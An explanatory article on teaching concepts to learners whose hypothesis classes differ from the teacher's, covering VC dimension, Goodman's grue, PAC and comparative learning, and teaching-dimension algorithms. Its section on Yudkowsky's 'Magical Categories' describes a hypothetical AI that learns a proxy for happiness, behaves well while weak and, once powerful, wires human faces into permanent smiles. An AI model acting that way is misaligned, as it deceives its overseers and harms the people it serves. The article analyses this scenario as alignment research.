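# Whether a Learner with a Different Hypothesis Class Can Learn the Concept Its Teacher Intends

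## What it means to agree beyond the examples

To teach a concept from examples, a teacher marks some cases yes or no. The learner looks for a rule that gives the same answers, then applies it to cases the teacher never marked. Spam filters work this way, and a child learning what counts as a dog does something similar. The task is hard because many rules give the same answers on the marked cases but different answers elsewhere. Which rule the learner settles on depends on the rules it can consider, and a machine may not consider the same ones as the person teaching it.

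### The same four examples for three learners

Suppose the cases are the whole numbers from 1 to 12 and the teacher means "3 to 8". She considers only rules of the form "from a to b". For a learner who does the same, four examples are enough to identify her rule: 2 no, 3 yes, 8 yes, 9 no. An interval that contains both 3 and 8 contains everything between them, and the two no's rule out a longer interval. Fewer examples would not be enough. Without "2 no", for instance, "2 to 8" would also fit.

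Now she gives the same four examples to a learner that can use only rules of the form "x is at least t". This learner cannot fit all four, because any such rule that includes 8 also includes 9. Its best choice is t = 3, which is wrong on 4 of the 12 cases (9, 10, 11 and 12).

A learner that allows up to two intervals has the opposite problem. It can fit the four examples in eighteen ways, including "3 to 8" and "3 and 8 and nothing else". The second rule is wrong on 4, 5, 6 and 7, which is again 4 of the 12 numbers, and a learner that prefers to answer yes as seldom as possible would pick it. To be certain of teaching a two-interval learner "3 to 8", the teacher would have to label all twelve numbers, because changing the answer on any one of them produces another rule that two intervals can express.

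| Rules the learner can consider | Number of rules | Rules that fit all four examples | Wrong answers on the 12 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x is at least t" | 13 | 0 | 4, with the best rule |
| One interval | 79 | 1 | 0 |
| Up to two intervals | 794 | 18 | 0 to 4, depending on the rule |

(Each count includes the rule that answers no to everything.)

The threshold learner's failure is visible because one of the four examples does not fit. But if the teacher drops "9 no", perhaps because the upper end seems obvious to her, t = 3 becomes the only threshold rule that fits all the remaining examples. It is still wrong on the same four numbers as before. Fitting every example is therefore weak evidence that the learner agrees with the teacher, even when only one of the learner's possible rules fits.

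### Basic terms

A *case*, which textbooks often call an "instance", is one item the learner has to classify. X is the set of all cases, here the numbers 1 to 12. The *intended concept*, or target, written h\*, is the yes-or-no rule the teacher wants the learner to learn. A *hypothesis class*, written H, is the set of rules a learner can end up with. The teacher also has a hypothesis class, which in the example is the set of single intervals.

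*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the same set-up with a newcomer to an island who has to judge from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. The book uses a predictor that memorises its sample to explain why a learner should restrict its class before seeing any data. This predictor repeats the known answer for every papaya already tasted and answers "not tasty" for all the rest. It fits the sample perfectly, but it is wrong half of the time in the book's example, where half of the fruit is tasty. The two-interval learner that answers yes only to 3 and 8 makes the same mistake on a small scale. Restricting the class guards against this mistake but requires an assumption about the target, called an inductive bias, and the threshold learner's assumption is a poor one.

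The *version space* is the set of rules in the learner's class that fit every example seen so far. After the four examples, it is empty for the threshold learner, has one rule for the single-interval learner, and has eighteen for the two-interval learner. A *teaching set*, loosely, is whatever labelled examples the teacher gives. Strictly, it is a set of examples that the target fits and no other rule in a given class does. The four examples are therefore a teaching set for single intervals but not for pairs of intervals.

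Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, use the strict sense and measure how small such a set can be. On the numbers 1 to 10, two examples, 8 labeled no and 9 labeled yes, single out the threshold rule "at least 9". If x ranges over all real numbers, no finite set is enough, because another threshold always fits between the highest no and the lowest yes. Yet a support vector machine, a standard learner that puts its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side, finds the exact threshold from two well-placed examples. It chooses from the same threshold rules but has a fixed preference among those that fit the examples, so a teacher who wants to predict its answers needs to know that preference as well as the class.

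The *disagreement rate* of a learned rule h is the probability that h differs from the intended concept h\* on a case x drawn from a stated distribution D, written P[h(x) ≠ h\*(x)]. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call it the error or the risk. If all twelve numbers are equally likely, both faulty rules in the example have a rate of one third. If the numbers above 8 turn up only once in a hundred draws, the rate of the rule t = 3 falls to 1%, even though the rule is the same. The rate can rise again if the mix of cases changes between testing and use, which is called distribution shift.

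A learning problem is *realizable* when the learner's class contains the intended concept. "3 to 8" is realizable for a learner with one interval or two, but not for the threshold learner, whose best rule would be wrong on 4 of the 12 numbers even after it had seen every label. The textbook's slightly weaker condition requires only that some rule in the class have zero error under the given distribution, so the threshold learner would satisfy it on any task where numbers above 8 never occur.

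The *VC dimension* of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds, rules of the form "at least t", because they can label any one number either way but cannot label the smaller of two numbers yes and the larger no. It is 2 for single intervals, which cannot label three numbers in increasing order yes, no, yes. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Properties of VC classes of sets* give 4 for unions of two intervals, which cannot produce the pattern yes, no, yes, no, yes.

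The VC dimension matters because when a class can label a set in every possible way, the labels on half of the set carry no information about the other half. For each way of labeling the other half, the class has a rule that fits both halves. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write, "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." However, a low VC dimension does not prove that the class contains the right rule. The threshold class has the lowest VC dimension of the three, but it is the only one that lacks "3 to 8".

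Finally, a *representation* is the set of features and similarities by which a learner describes cases. In the papaya example, the features are colour and softness. Two papayas alike in both may still taste different, in which case no rule based on those features can be right about both. Whether a concept is simple or impossible to learn depends on the representation. In the number example, if the learner's only feature is "odd or even", every rule it can form is wrong on exactly 6 of the 12 cases. If it instead uses each number's distance from 5.5, "3 to 8" becomes "distance at most 2.5", a single threshold that the examples 8 yes and 9 no are enough to teach.

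### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a famous puzzle out of this dependence in *The New Riddle of Induction*, a chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He starts by observing that instances support some generalisations and not others. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do. But finding that one man in a room is a third son doesn't make it more credible that the other men there are. Both inferences have the same grammatical form, so form cannot explain why one is good and the other bad.

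Goodman then invents a predicate. Something is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain time t and it is green, or if no one examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined before t is green, and every one of them is also grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. About the next emerald, first examined after t, the two rules disagree, because a grue emerald examined then would be blue. (No stone has to change colour for this. *Goodman’s original definition of grue*, which collects the exact wordings, quotes a later remark in which he calls that reading a misunderstanding.)

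Like the two rules in the number example, green and grue lie in the same version space. But the teacher of "3 to 8" could have ruled out "3 and 8 and nothing else" by labelling the number 5. Nobody can rule out grue this way before time t, because the two rules differ only on cases that nobody has yet examined.

We can't rule out grue just because its definition mentions a time and green's does not, since that difference depends on which words are basic. Goodman makes this point by adding "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen as basic words would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen", which mentions a time. Banning every hypothesis that can be restated with a reference to a particular place or thing doesn't help either, because the ban would exclude everything. Even "All grass is green" is equivalent to "All grass in London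 or elsewhere is green". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that the two vocabularies mirror each other in all their syntactic and semantic properties, so no syntactic or semantic criterion favours either one.

Goodman's own solution is to choose, between two hypotheses with the same record, the one whose predicate is better entrenched. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have used it in far more predictions. This rule adequately describes how people choose, and it explains why two people who share a language rarely notice the problem. It doesn't guarantee that a learner with a different past will choose the same way, since that learner may have other predicates entrenched or none at all. Many machines are in this position. Goodman regarded prediction from past to future as one instance of a wider problem, projecting from any set of cases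 to others, and teaching a concept by examples is another instance.

### Magical categories

In *Magical Categories* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the point to artificial intelligence. He criticised Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train simple machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more capable machines as the thing they value. Yudkowsky had objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would surely recognise expressions better than people do, and would not be fooled by a picture.

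According to the essay, telling two images apart is trivial, but sorting new images as the teacher would is a different kind of task. Suppose the training data contain three smiles labelled yes, and eight frowns, cats and vehicles labelled no. The machine is then given eleven new items, two of which are molecular smiley faces. One rule counts those two as smiles and another does not. Both rules fit all the training data, so which one the machine adopts depends on how it generalises. Yudkowsky describes the labels as a shadow that the intended concept casts on the data, since many different concepts can produce the same labels.

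He also counts the possible concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 such images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into yes and no. A learner with no inductive bias would need a label for every image. That is correct, but nobody builds such a learner. The count proves that generalising depends almost entirely on bias, but it doesn't show how close a given machine's bias comes to a person's. On the essay's own example, the gap has turned out smaller than one might have feared in 2008. Present-day language models, trained on an enormous amount of human writing, have no trouble telling a molecular smiley face from a happy person.

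Another of the essay's arguments is stronger because it does not assume a naive learner. Some considerations play no part in labelling the old cases and only become relevant with new ones. The essay points out that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off a patient's life support is murder. Nobody was on life support then, so the considerations relevant to that question never affected a label. The teacher herself may have no settled answer until the case arises, and even a better learner could not infer one from examples that lack the relevant information.

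### Labels, teacher and meaning

People who say that a machine "has learned the concept" may mean any of three things, and a learner can succeed at one and fail at the next. The weakest meaning is that the learner's rule matches the labels it received. Anyone can check this by counting, and the threshold learner passes once the example "9 no" is missing.

A stronger claim is that the rule gives the same answers the teacher would give on new cases. Counting correct answers on the old examples cannot establish this, and even a test on new ones can mislead. Yudkowsky retells a story, whose source he never found and which may not be true, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They trained it on 100 photographs and kept back another 100, all of which it then classified correctly. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had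 photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Even if the story is false, it shows why we need to specify which new cases we mean. The photographs the researchers kept back were new, but the weather still matched the presence of tanks, so the test could not reveal that the network had learned the wrong rule.

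The strongest claim is that the rule matches what the teacher meant. In the number example this adds nothing, because the teacher labels by the rule she has in mind. Outside such examples, people mislabel things, and they label things that only stand in for what they care about. Hibbard's proposal also illustrates this second problem. The machine could learn the concept "smile" perfectly, and agree with Hibbard about every face it ever saw, without giving him what he wanted, which was for people to be happy. According to Yudkowsky, it would behave well while it was weak, when pleasing its programmers was its only way to produce smiles, but once powerful enough it would wire human faces into a permanent smile. A learner can also miss what the teacher meant when it infers a goal from the teacher's behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning.

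## Checking whether the learner can represent the intended concept

No set of examples can teach a rule that lies outside the learner's hypothesis class. So before choosing examples, a teacher should find out whether the class contains the intended concept, only an approximation to it, or the concept along with many competing rules. She usually can't inspect the class directly, because few learning systems come with a list of their possible rules, but she can look for signs in how the learner behaves.

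### What the teacher can observe

If the number of cases is finite and the class lacks the intended concept, there is some set of correctly labelled examples that no rule in the class fits. A teacher can look for such a set by adding borderline cases and exceptions until the learner can no longer fit them all, as happened when the threshold learner was given "9 no". The learner may also fail because a label is wrong or because its search missed a rule that the class contains, so it is worth checking the labels and running the search again before concluding that the class lacks the concept.

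A class that contains only a close approximation of the concept is harder to recognise, since the approximation may fit every example in a small sample. The problem shows in the learning curve, which plots the error on fresh cases against the number of training examples. The curve falls at first and then levels off above zero. If a learner with a larger class, trained on the same examples, levels off at a lower error, the original class was at least part of the problem. If it doesn't, the cause may be faulty labels or, as with the two papayas, features that miss a relevant difference.

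If the hypothesis class contains the intended concept along with many rival rules that fit the same examples, the learner can fit every example and still learn the wrong rule. The teacher can check for this by training the learner several times from different random starting points and comparing the resulting rules on unlabelled cases. If two rules fit every example but differ on 20% of cases, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those cases, so at least one rule disagrees with the intended concept on 10% or more of all cases. Agreement among the rules is only weak evidence that they are right, because the training procedure may produce the same wrong rule every time.

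### Realizable and agnostic learning

Learning theory offers guarantees for these situations. Its standard framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution D on which the learner will be tested. The teacher chooses an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ, and the theory gives a number of examples that is enough to meet both.

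*Realizable learning* guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule's disagreement rate is at most ε. The minimum number of examples needed for this is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, where d is the VC dimension, according to *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026).

*Agnostic learning* doesn't assume that the class contains the target, so the labels may come from any rule or contain noise. It guarantees only that the learned rule's error is at most L\* + ε, where L\* is the error of the best rule in the class. The number of examples needed rises to (d + log(1/δ))/ε², again up to a constant. For single intervals, with d = 2 and both ε and δ at 5%, this formula gives about 2,000 examples, compared with about 100 when the class is assumed to contain the target.

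L\* is the *approximation error*. The *estimation error* is the further error that arises because the learner has seen only a sample. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes the field's central theorem as a relation between VC dimension, sample size, accuracy and confidence. Because the theorem doesn't include approximation error, a teacher can use it to work out how quickly the learner will approach the best rule in its class, but not how good that rule is.

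Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, join the two settings in a single bound. Write k for d + log(1/δ) and n for the number of examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, their learner's error is at most

L\* + C · (√(L\* · k/n) + k/n),

where C is a constant. In the worst case, no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. When L\* is zero, the square root disappears and the error falls in proportion to 1/n. When L\* is above zero, both terms in the bracket still shrink towards nothing, but L\* stays. The table shows the bound for single intervals with δ at 5%, so that k is about 5, and with C set to 1 for illustration.

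| Examples | Class contains the target | Best rule in the class is wrong on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 22.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 12.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 10.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 10.1% |

The table shows only the shape of the curve. Mathiasen and colleagues prove a constant of 7 · 10⁸, which would put the 5% in the first row at 70 billion examples. Real learners usually need far fewer, but a teacher can't get a realistic number from the theorem.

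A "proper" learner, which always ends up with a rule from its class, cannot have an error rate below L\*. The learner in this theorem is "improper", meaning that its final rule may lie outside the class, and the class serves only as a standard of comparison. Such a learner could do better than L\*, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The obvious proper method is *minimum-error fitting* (also called empirical risk minimization), which picks the rule in the class with the fewest errors on the examples. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), this method achieves the optimal sample size in the agnostic case. In the realizable case, proper learners need more examples than the best improper ones, by a factor that grows with log(1/ε).

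One can sometimes estimate the floor, the error of the best rule in the class, without learning that rule. *Active Tolerant Testing* (Blum and Hu, 2017) does this for unions of d intervals. Its algorithm starts from a pool of unlabelled cases, asks for the labels of a few, and estimates the floor to within ε. The number of labels is proportional to (1/ε⁶) · log(1/ε) and doesn't depend on d, whereas the number needed to learn the rule grows with d. But 1/ε⁶ is so large that, with constants ignored and ε at 10%, estimating the floor needs fewer labels than learning the rule only when the class allows more than about ten thousand intervals. For a simple class, training the learner and measuring its error takes fewer labels. *Active Local Learning* (2020) has a similar result for functions with a limited rate of change, where the number of labels doesn't depend on the limit.

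### Comparative learning

Agnostic learning allows the labels to follow any pattern. A teacher's labels are usually less arbitrary, since only some rules are concepts she might plausibly mean, and a learner could use that. Hu and Peale (2022), in *Comparative Learning*, study this possibility by assuming that the labels come from some rule s in a *source class* S. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must produce a rule f whose error is at most ε above that of the best rule in a *benchmark class* B. Hu and Peale were motivated by research on fairness and don't discuss teachers, but we can read S as the concepts the teacher might intend and B as the rules available to the learner. If S and B are the same, this is realizable learning. If S contains every possible rule, it is agnostic learning with noise-free labels.

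A sample size calculated from either class alone is sufficient. A learner that can recover any rule in S will do at least about as well as any rule in B, and an agnostic learner for B meets the requirement whatever S is. But both sample sizes can be far larger than necessary. The number of examples needed depends on the *mutual VC dimension*, written VC(S, B), which is the size of the largest set of cases that each class can label in every possible way. It can't exceed the VC dimension of either class, and if one class contains the other, it equals the VC dimension of the smaller one. It can be lower than both when the two classes vary their labels on different cases.

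Hu and Peale give an extreme example, which can be illustrated with emails. Suppose some emails come from inside a company and the rest from outside, with unlimited variety in each group. The teacher's possible rules all accept internal mail and may sort external mail in any way, while the learner's all accept external mail and may sort internal mail in any way. Both classes have infinite VC dimension, but there is no email that both can label either way, so the mutual VC dimension is zero.

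In this case the learner needs no examples, because it can accept every email. That rule is wrong only on external emails that the teacher would reject, and every rule in B accepts those too, so no rule in B does better.

Minimum-error fitting can fail badly on the same problem. Suppose the teacher accepts everything. The rule "accept everything" belongs to B and makes no errors, so the learner's error must now be at most ε. Suppose there are a million equally likely emails, half of them internal, and the learner has seen a thousand. One rule in B accepts the 500 or so internal emails in the sample and rejects all other internal mail. It fits every example but is wrong on almost half of the million. A huge number of similar rules fit equally well, so sample error gives the learner no reason to choose "accept everything" over them.

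Hu and Peale prove that the mutual VC dimension is the right measure by combining the two classes into a single class of *agreement hypotheses*, one for each pair of rules s and b. An agreement hypothesis gives the same answer as s and b where they agree and is undefined where they differ. An undefined answer counts as an error.

1. The agreement hypotheses can label a set of cases in every possible way exactly when S and B both can, because each labelling requires an s and a b that both produce it. The VC dimension of this combined class is therefore VC(S, B).
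2. If the labels come from s, then s is always right, so the agreement hypothesis of s and b is wrong exactly where b is wrong. The combined class therefore contains a match for every rule in B, and an agnostic learner for the combined class does what comparative learning requires. This gives an upper bound on the number of examples.
3. If some agreement hypothesis fits the labels perfectly, then its s and its b both do. The best rule in B then has zero error, and a comparative learner must get within ε of it. So any comparative learner is also a realizable learner for the combined class, which gives a lower bound.

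In the email example, an agreement hypothesis can accept an email or leave it undefined but can never reject it, so accepting every email is a safe answer.

The proof relies on earlier work about rules that leave some cases undefined. *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) proves that a class of such rules is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, as with ordinary classes. But a learner can no longer rely on picking a rule from the class. In one of the paper's examples, each rule answers no on half of the cases and is undefined on the other half. The answer "always no" is correct wherever the target is defined, and a learner can give it without any data. A learner that must pick a rule from the class has to guess which half the target is defined on, and it will guess badly until it has seen a large share of the cases. The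 paper's general algorithm never writes down a rule, but goes back to the whole training set for each new case, as nearest-neighbour methods do.

Let m be the mutual VC dimension. Hu and Peale show that a number of examples proportional to (m · log²(m/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough. They also show that when m is at least 2, the learner needs a number at least proportional to (m + log(1/δ))/ε. Comparative learning is therefore possible from a finite sample exactly when m is finite. Zou has since removed the squared logarithm for agnostic learning of partially defined rules, and the second step of the proof carries that improvement over to comparative learning. This still leaves a gap between the 1/ε² in the upper bound and the 1/ε in the lower bound.

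A low mutual VC dimension means only that the learner needs few examples to get close to the best rule in B. Suppose the teacher in the email example rejects all external mail, and half of all mail is external. A learner that accepts everything is wrong half the time but still fully meets the requirement, because no rule in B does better. The interval teacher and the threshold learner have a mutual VC dimension of 1, so a modest sample brings the learner close to the best threshold, which is still wrong on a third of the cases. Success at comparative learning means agreement with the teacher only when B contains a good approximation to the target.

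The theorem also assumes a learner designed with both classes in mind. An ordinary system that fits its training data has no access to S and doesn't benefit from the teacher's restraint. Even a learner that uses S may end up with a rule outside both classes, so a teacher can't predict its behaviour by listing the rules in either one. After a distribution shift, a rule that once did nearly as well as the best rule in B may do much worse.

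Swapping S and B changes the number of examples the learner needs relatively little, because the definition of mutual VC dimension treats the two classes alike. This symmetry depends on the learner not knowing the distribution in advance. Hu and Peale give a counterexample for a known distribution, which we can scale to 400 equally likely cases. Suppose the teacher's class consists of the rules that label exactly 100 cases yes, and the learner's benchmark class consists of the rules that label exactly 200 cases yes. The answer "always no", which belongs to neither class, is wrong on 100 cases. Every benchmark rule labels yes at least 100 cases that the teacher labels no, so "always no" does at least as well as any of them and the learner needs no examples. If we swap the classes, the best benchmark rule is wrong on 100 cases, but "always no" is wrong on 200. With ε at 5%, the learner now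 needs at least 40 examples.

### Learning over a collection of classes

Hu and Peale extend their method to any number of classes, but the learner then only has to match the share of cases that a set of rules, one from each class, all get right. Adding a class can never raise that standard and may lower it. However, a teacher is more likely to have several classes available and not know which of them comes close to her concept.

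Pour and Ben-David (2025), in *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes*, address this problem. Their learner receives a whole collection of classes, and its error is close to the best available compromise between a class's approximation error and its complexity. More exactly, for each class H the bound adds the error of the best rule in H to a term of the order of

√(((VC(H) + log τ) · log² n + log(1/δ))/n),

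and the learner does as well as the class with the lowest total. The new quantity is τ, the *growth parameter*. Two classes count as the same on a sample if they can produce the same labellings on every part of it, and τ is the largest number of different classes that a sample of size 2n can distinguish. Only its logarithm enters the bound, so a very large collection may cost little.

One of their applications assumes that nearby cases usually have the same label, without specifying how near. Each distance r defines a class of rules that never give opposite labels to two cases within r of each other, leaving cases undefined where necessary. A large r makes the class easy to learn, but its rules must leave many cases undefined if the true labels change over short distances. A small r lets the rules leave fewer cases undefined but makes the class harder to learn. There are infinitely many values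 of r, but a sample of n cases can distinguish two of them only if the distance between some pair of cases lies between them. The growth parameter is therefore at most of the order of n², and the learner can compete with the best r without knowing it in advance.

The usual approach, structural risk minimization, gives each class a weight before seeing any data and penalises classes with low weights. This works badly when the right class has a low weight. Pour and Ben-David construct a collection of classes in which, for any sample size n, there is a distribution on which the standard method will, with high probability, choose a hypothesis that is wrong half of the time. On the same distribution, their own learner's error shrinks roughly as log n/√n.

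The growth parameter can also be too pessimistic. The paper describes a collection where it grows exponentially even though minimum-error fitting learns the combined class easily. The proposed learner also trains a separate learner for each class on many subsets of the training data, so the result applies to the number of examples, not to computing time. If a teacher's learning curve has levelled off at too high an error, adding richer classes to the collection needn't require many extra examples, as long as the growth parameter stays small. But the error will level off lower only if one of the new classes contains a rule closer to the concept she intends.

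## Choosing examples for a learner whose hypotheses are unknown

When the learner's hypothesis class contains the intended concept, well-chosen examples can single out that concept. The number of examples needed depends on which other hypotheses the learner might adopt. A teacher who knows those hypotheses can choose all her examples in advance. If she doesn't know them, her examples may rule out every wrong hypothesis for one learner but not for another, so her best remedy is to test the learner as she teaches.

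### Teaching dimension

The *teaching dimension* of a rule is the size of its smallest teaching set, in the strict sense of "teaching set". The teaching dimension of a class is the largest teaching dimension of any rule in it. The idea goes back to work by Ayumi Shinohara and Satoru Miyano in 1991 and Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns in 1995.

Among single intervals on the numbers 1 to 12, "3 to 8" has a teaching dimension of 4. The hardest rule to teach in that class labels every number no. Each number is an interval by itself, so the teacher has to label all twelve numbers no to exclude every other rule. The class therefore has a teaching dimension of 12, although its VC dimension is only 2.

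These numbers assume that the teacher knows the learner's class exactly. If the two also share a convention about how she picks examples, she can use fewer. Suppose both know that she always gives the two ends of the interval, and gives no examples when the answer is always no. Then "3 yes, 8 yes" must mean "3 to 8", because she would have given different ends for a longer interval. Such a convention is *non-clashing*, meaning that for any two rules, the examples for at least one of them include a case on which the rules differ. The *no-clash teaching dimension* is the largest number of examples that any rule needs under the best such convention, which here is 2. In *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, Liu and Li (2026) announced a proof that this number never exceeds the VC dimension for finite classes, but later that year Khazaliya and Kuske (2026) still described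 the question as open in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*. Either way, the convention works only if both the teacher and the learner know the class.

### A teacher who neither knows the class nor watches the learner

In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) asked how well a teacher can do without knowing the learner's hypothesis class. They call the teacher "oblivious" if she gives all her examples at the start and never looks at what the learner does with them. The teacher knows only that the learner's class contains the intended concept and that the learner will fit whatever examples it receives.

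Six cases illustrate their first construction. Each has three numerical features, either all positive or all negative, and the concept the teacher intends is "yes if they are positive".

| Case | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| D | −1 | −2 | −3 | no |
| E | −2 | −1 | −3 | no |
| F | −2 | −3 | −1 | no |

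The learner looks at only one feature and answers yes when its value is above some threshold. If the teacher knows that the learner uses feature 1, she needs only A and D. Their values on that feature are 1 and −1, and any threshold that separates them also separates the other four. She needs only B and E for a learner that uses feature 2, and C and F for one that uses feature 3.

If the teacher doesn't know which feature the learner uses, she has to show it all six cases. Suppose she leaves out A. A learner that uses feature 1 then has two yes examples, both with the value 2, and may set its threshold at 1.5, which fits all five examples but gets A wrong. The same can happen with any other case she omits. With k features and 2k cases built this way, two examples are enough if the teacher knows the learner's feature, but an oblivious teacher needs all 2k. Common advice is to teach with cases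 close to the boundary, but which cases are close depends on the learner's representation.

In the second construction, all the learners describe the cases in the same way but differ in where their rules allow fine detail. For example, a teacher might have 1,000 bank transfers, 100 from each of ten branches, none of them fraudulent. Each learner can believe either that there is no fraud or that exactly one transfer from a particular branch is fraudulent, and that branch is different for each learner. A teacher who knows the learner's branch has to label the 100 transfers from it, but one who doesn't has to label all 1,000, because any transfer she skips could be the one the learner thinks is fraudulent.

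Each class in both constructions has a VC dimension of 1, so an oblivious teacher can do badly even when the VC dimension is low. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that in the worst case she can do no better than giving random examples. A teacher with a short list of candidate classes can do better by combining a teaching set for each class. The number of examples she needs is then at most the number of classes times the size of the largest set. With two candidate features in the table above, four examples would be enough.

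### Quizzing the learner

A teacher who can test the learner between lessons needs far fewer examples, even if she can't see how it works inside. In the interactive version of the problem, the learner responds to each batch of examples with a rule that fits everything so far. The teacher can apply that rule to any case and compare the answer with her own. (Dasgupta and colleagues also consider a learner that reports which cases it is unsure of.)

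Each example rules out some wrong rules, but the teacher has no list of the rules she must rule out. She discovers them one at a time, as the learner proposes them. Computer scientists had already studied a problem of this form, called online set cover, in which someone must cover items as they arrive without knowing what will come next. The teaching algorithm adapts a known solution to that problem. It needs an upper limit on |H|, the number of rules in the learner's class, and an acceptable chance of failure, δ.

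1. The teacher gives every case the same small weight, 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of cases. She also draws a random cut-off for each case from an exponential distribution with mean 1/ln(|H|/δ). With a thousand rules and δ at 5%, the average cut-off is about 0.1.
2. The learner proposes a rule. She quizzes it on every case and lists the ones it gets wrong. If there are none, she stops.
3. If the weights of the wrong cases add up to less than 1, she doubles each of them, and goes on doubling until the total reaches at least 1.
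4. Whenever a doubling lifts a case above its cut-off for the first time, she teaches that case with its correct answer. Then she returns to step 2.

Suppose there are a million cases and the learner's first rule is wrong on 100,000 of them. The weights of those 100,000 cases add up to 0.1, so four doublings bring the total to 1.6. Each case still has a tiny weight and is unlikely to pass its cut-off, but with so many cases, about sixteen do. If the rule is wrong on only one case, that case's weight doubles twenty times and the case almost certainly passes. The examples will therefore almost certainly include one that contradicts a wrong rule, whether the rule makes many mistakes or few. Cases that several successive rules get wrong are the most likely to become examples.

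The average number of examples is at most

(1 + t · log₂(2|X|)) · (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

where t is the size of the smallest teaching set for the learner's actual class. To prove this, Dasgupta and colleagues compare the procedure with that smallest set, which the teacher doesn't know. Every wrong rule must make a mistake on at least one of its t cases, or it would fit the whole set. So each doubling in step 3 doubles the weight of at least one of those t cases. No weight can rise above 2, because a case doubles only while it belongs to a group whose total is below 1. A weight that starts at 1/|X| can therefore double at most log₂(2|X|) times, and there are at most t · log₂(2|X|) doublings altogether. Each adds less than 1 to the combined weight of all cases, which starts at 1. This gives the first bracket. The second appears because the chance that a case passes its cut-off is at most its final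 weight times ln(|H|/δ).

The same cut-offs make failure unlikely. Once the weights of a rule's wrong cases total at least 1, the chance that none of those cases has become an example is at most δ/|H|, so the chance that this happens for any of the |H| rules is at most δ. A teacher would notice a failure because the learner could keep proposing the same wrong rule while the procedure produced no new examples. She could then start again with new cut-offs, or with a higher limit on |H| if she suspects the first was too low.

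For t = 2, a million cases, a thousand rules and δ = 0.05, the first bracket is about 42.9 and the second about 9.9, which gives about 425 examples. A teacher who knew the class would need two, and an oblivious one might need a million. Doubling the number of cases would add only about 20 examples, and doubling the number of rules about 30.

To achieve this saving, the teacher has to quiz the learner on every case in every round. In this example, that may mean about 42 rounds and 42 million answers. Only software can supply that many, and Dasgupta and colleagues recommend the method for teaching machines. No other method avoids the problem entirely. Suppose the learner can entertain only two rules, the intended concept and one that differs from it on a single case. One example of that case is enough to teach the concept, but the teacher can't know that the learner has it right until she has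 quizzed the learner on that case or taught it. If she can accept a small rate of disagreement, she can use a random pool of cases instead of all of them.

The teacher must also know the correct answer to every question in the quiz, so the method reduces how many examples the learner has to study but not how many cases the teacher has to judge. This matters little if she can state her rule and let a computer apply it. But if she has to judge each case herself, as with concepts like "unfair" or "dangerous", she must label every case before the lesson starts, and might as well give the learner all the labels.

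Dasgupta and colleagues tested the method by shrinking training sets whose labels already existed, stopping once the learner's accuracy came within one percentage point of what it achieved with all the data. One set had 4,000 points in two crescent shapes. A support vector machine trained on all of them used 123 points to define its boundary, but the algorithm found 19 that were enough. It presented them in five batches, and the first two points brought accuracy above 75%. On MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, another support vector machine needed 4,445 images, or about 7%. The method can evidently find small teaching sets for ordinary learners. But these results don't test the guarantee that the learner will agree with the teacher on every case, because a learner within a point of its usual accuracy can still be wrong on many of them.

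### When the learner's class lacks the intended concept

The procedure stops only when the learner gets every case right, which never happens if the intended concept is outside the learner's hypothesis class. The examples may eventually contradict every rule in that class, leaving the learner with none to propose.

In *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner’s Behaviour*, Cicalese, Filho and colleagues (2020) ask the teacher to lead the learner to the best approximation of the intended concept in the learner's hypothesis class, without knowing that class. Freitas Filho (2023), one of the same researchers, presents this extension of the teaching problem as the more realistic case in the doctoral thesis *Aprendizado com Restrição de Tempo*, and bases the algorithm on a generalised form of online set cover.

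The threshold learner shows why changing the goal requires changing the method. A teacher who knows that the learner's best rule for "3 to 8" is "at least 3" can teach that rule with two examples, 2 (no) and 3 (yes). If the learner accepts only rules that fit every example, adding 9 (no) would leave it with no rule. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors can end up with a worse rule if the teacher adds 9, 10, 11 and 12, all labeled no. "At least 3" then makes four errors on the examples, while "no to everything" makes only one, on the number 3. The learner switches to "no to everything", which is wrong on six of the twelve numbers instead of four.

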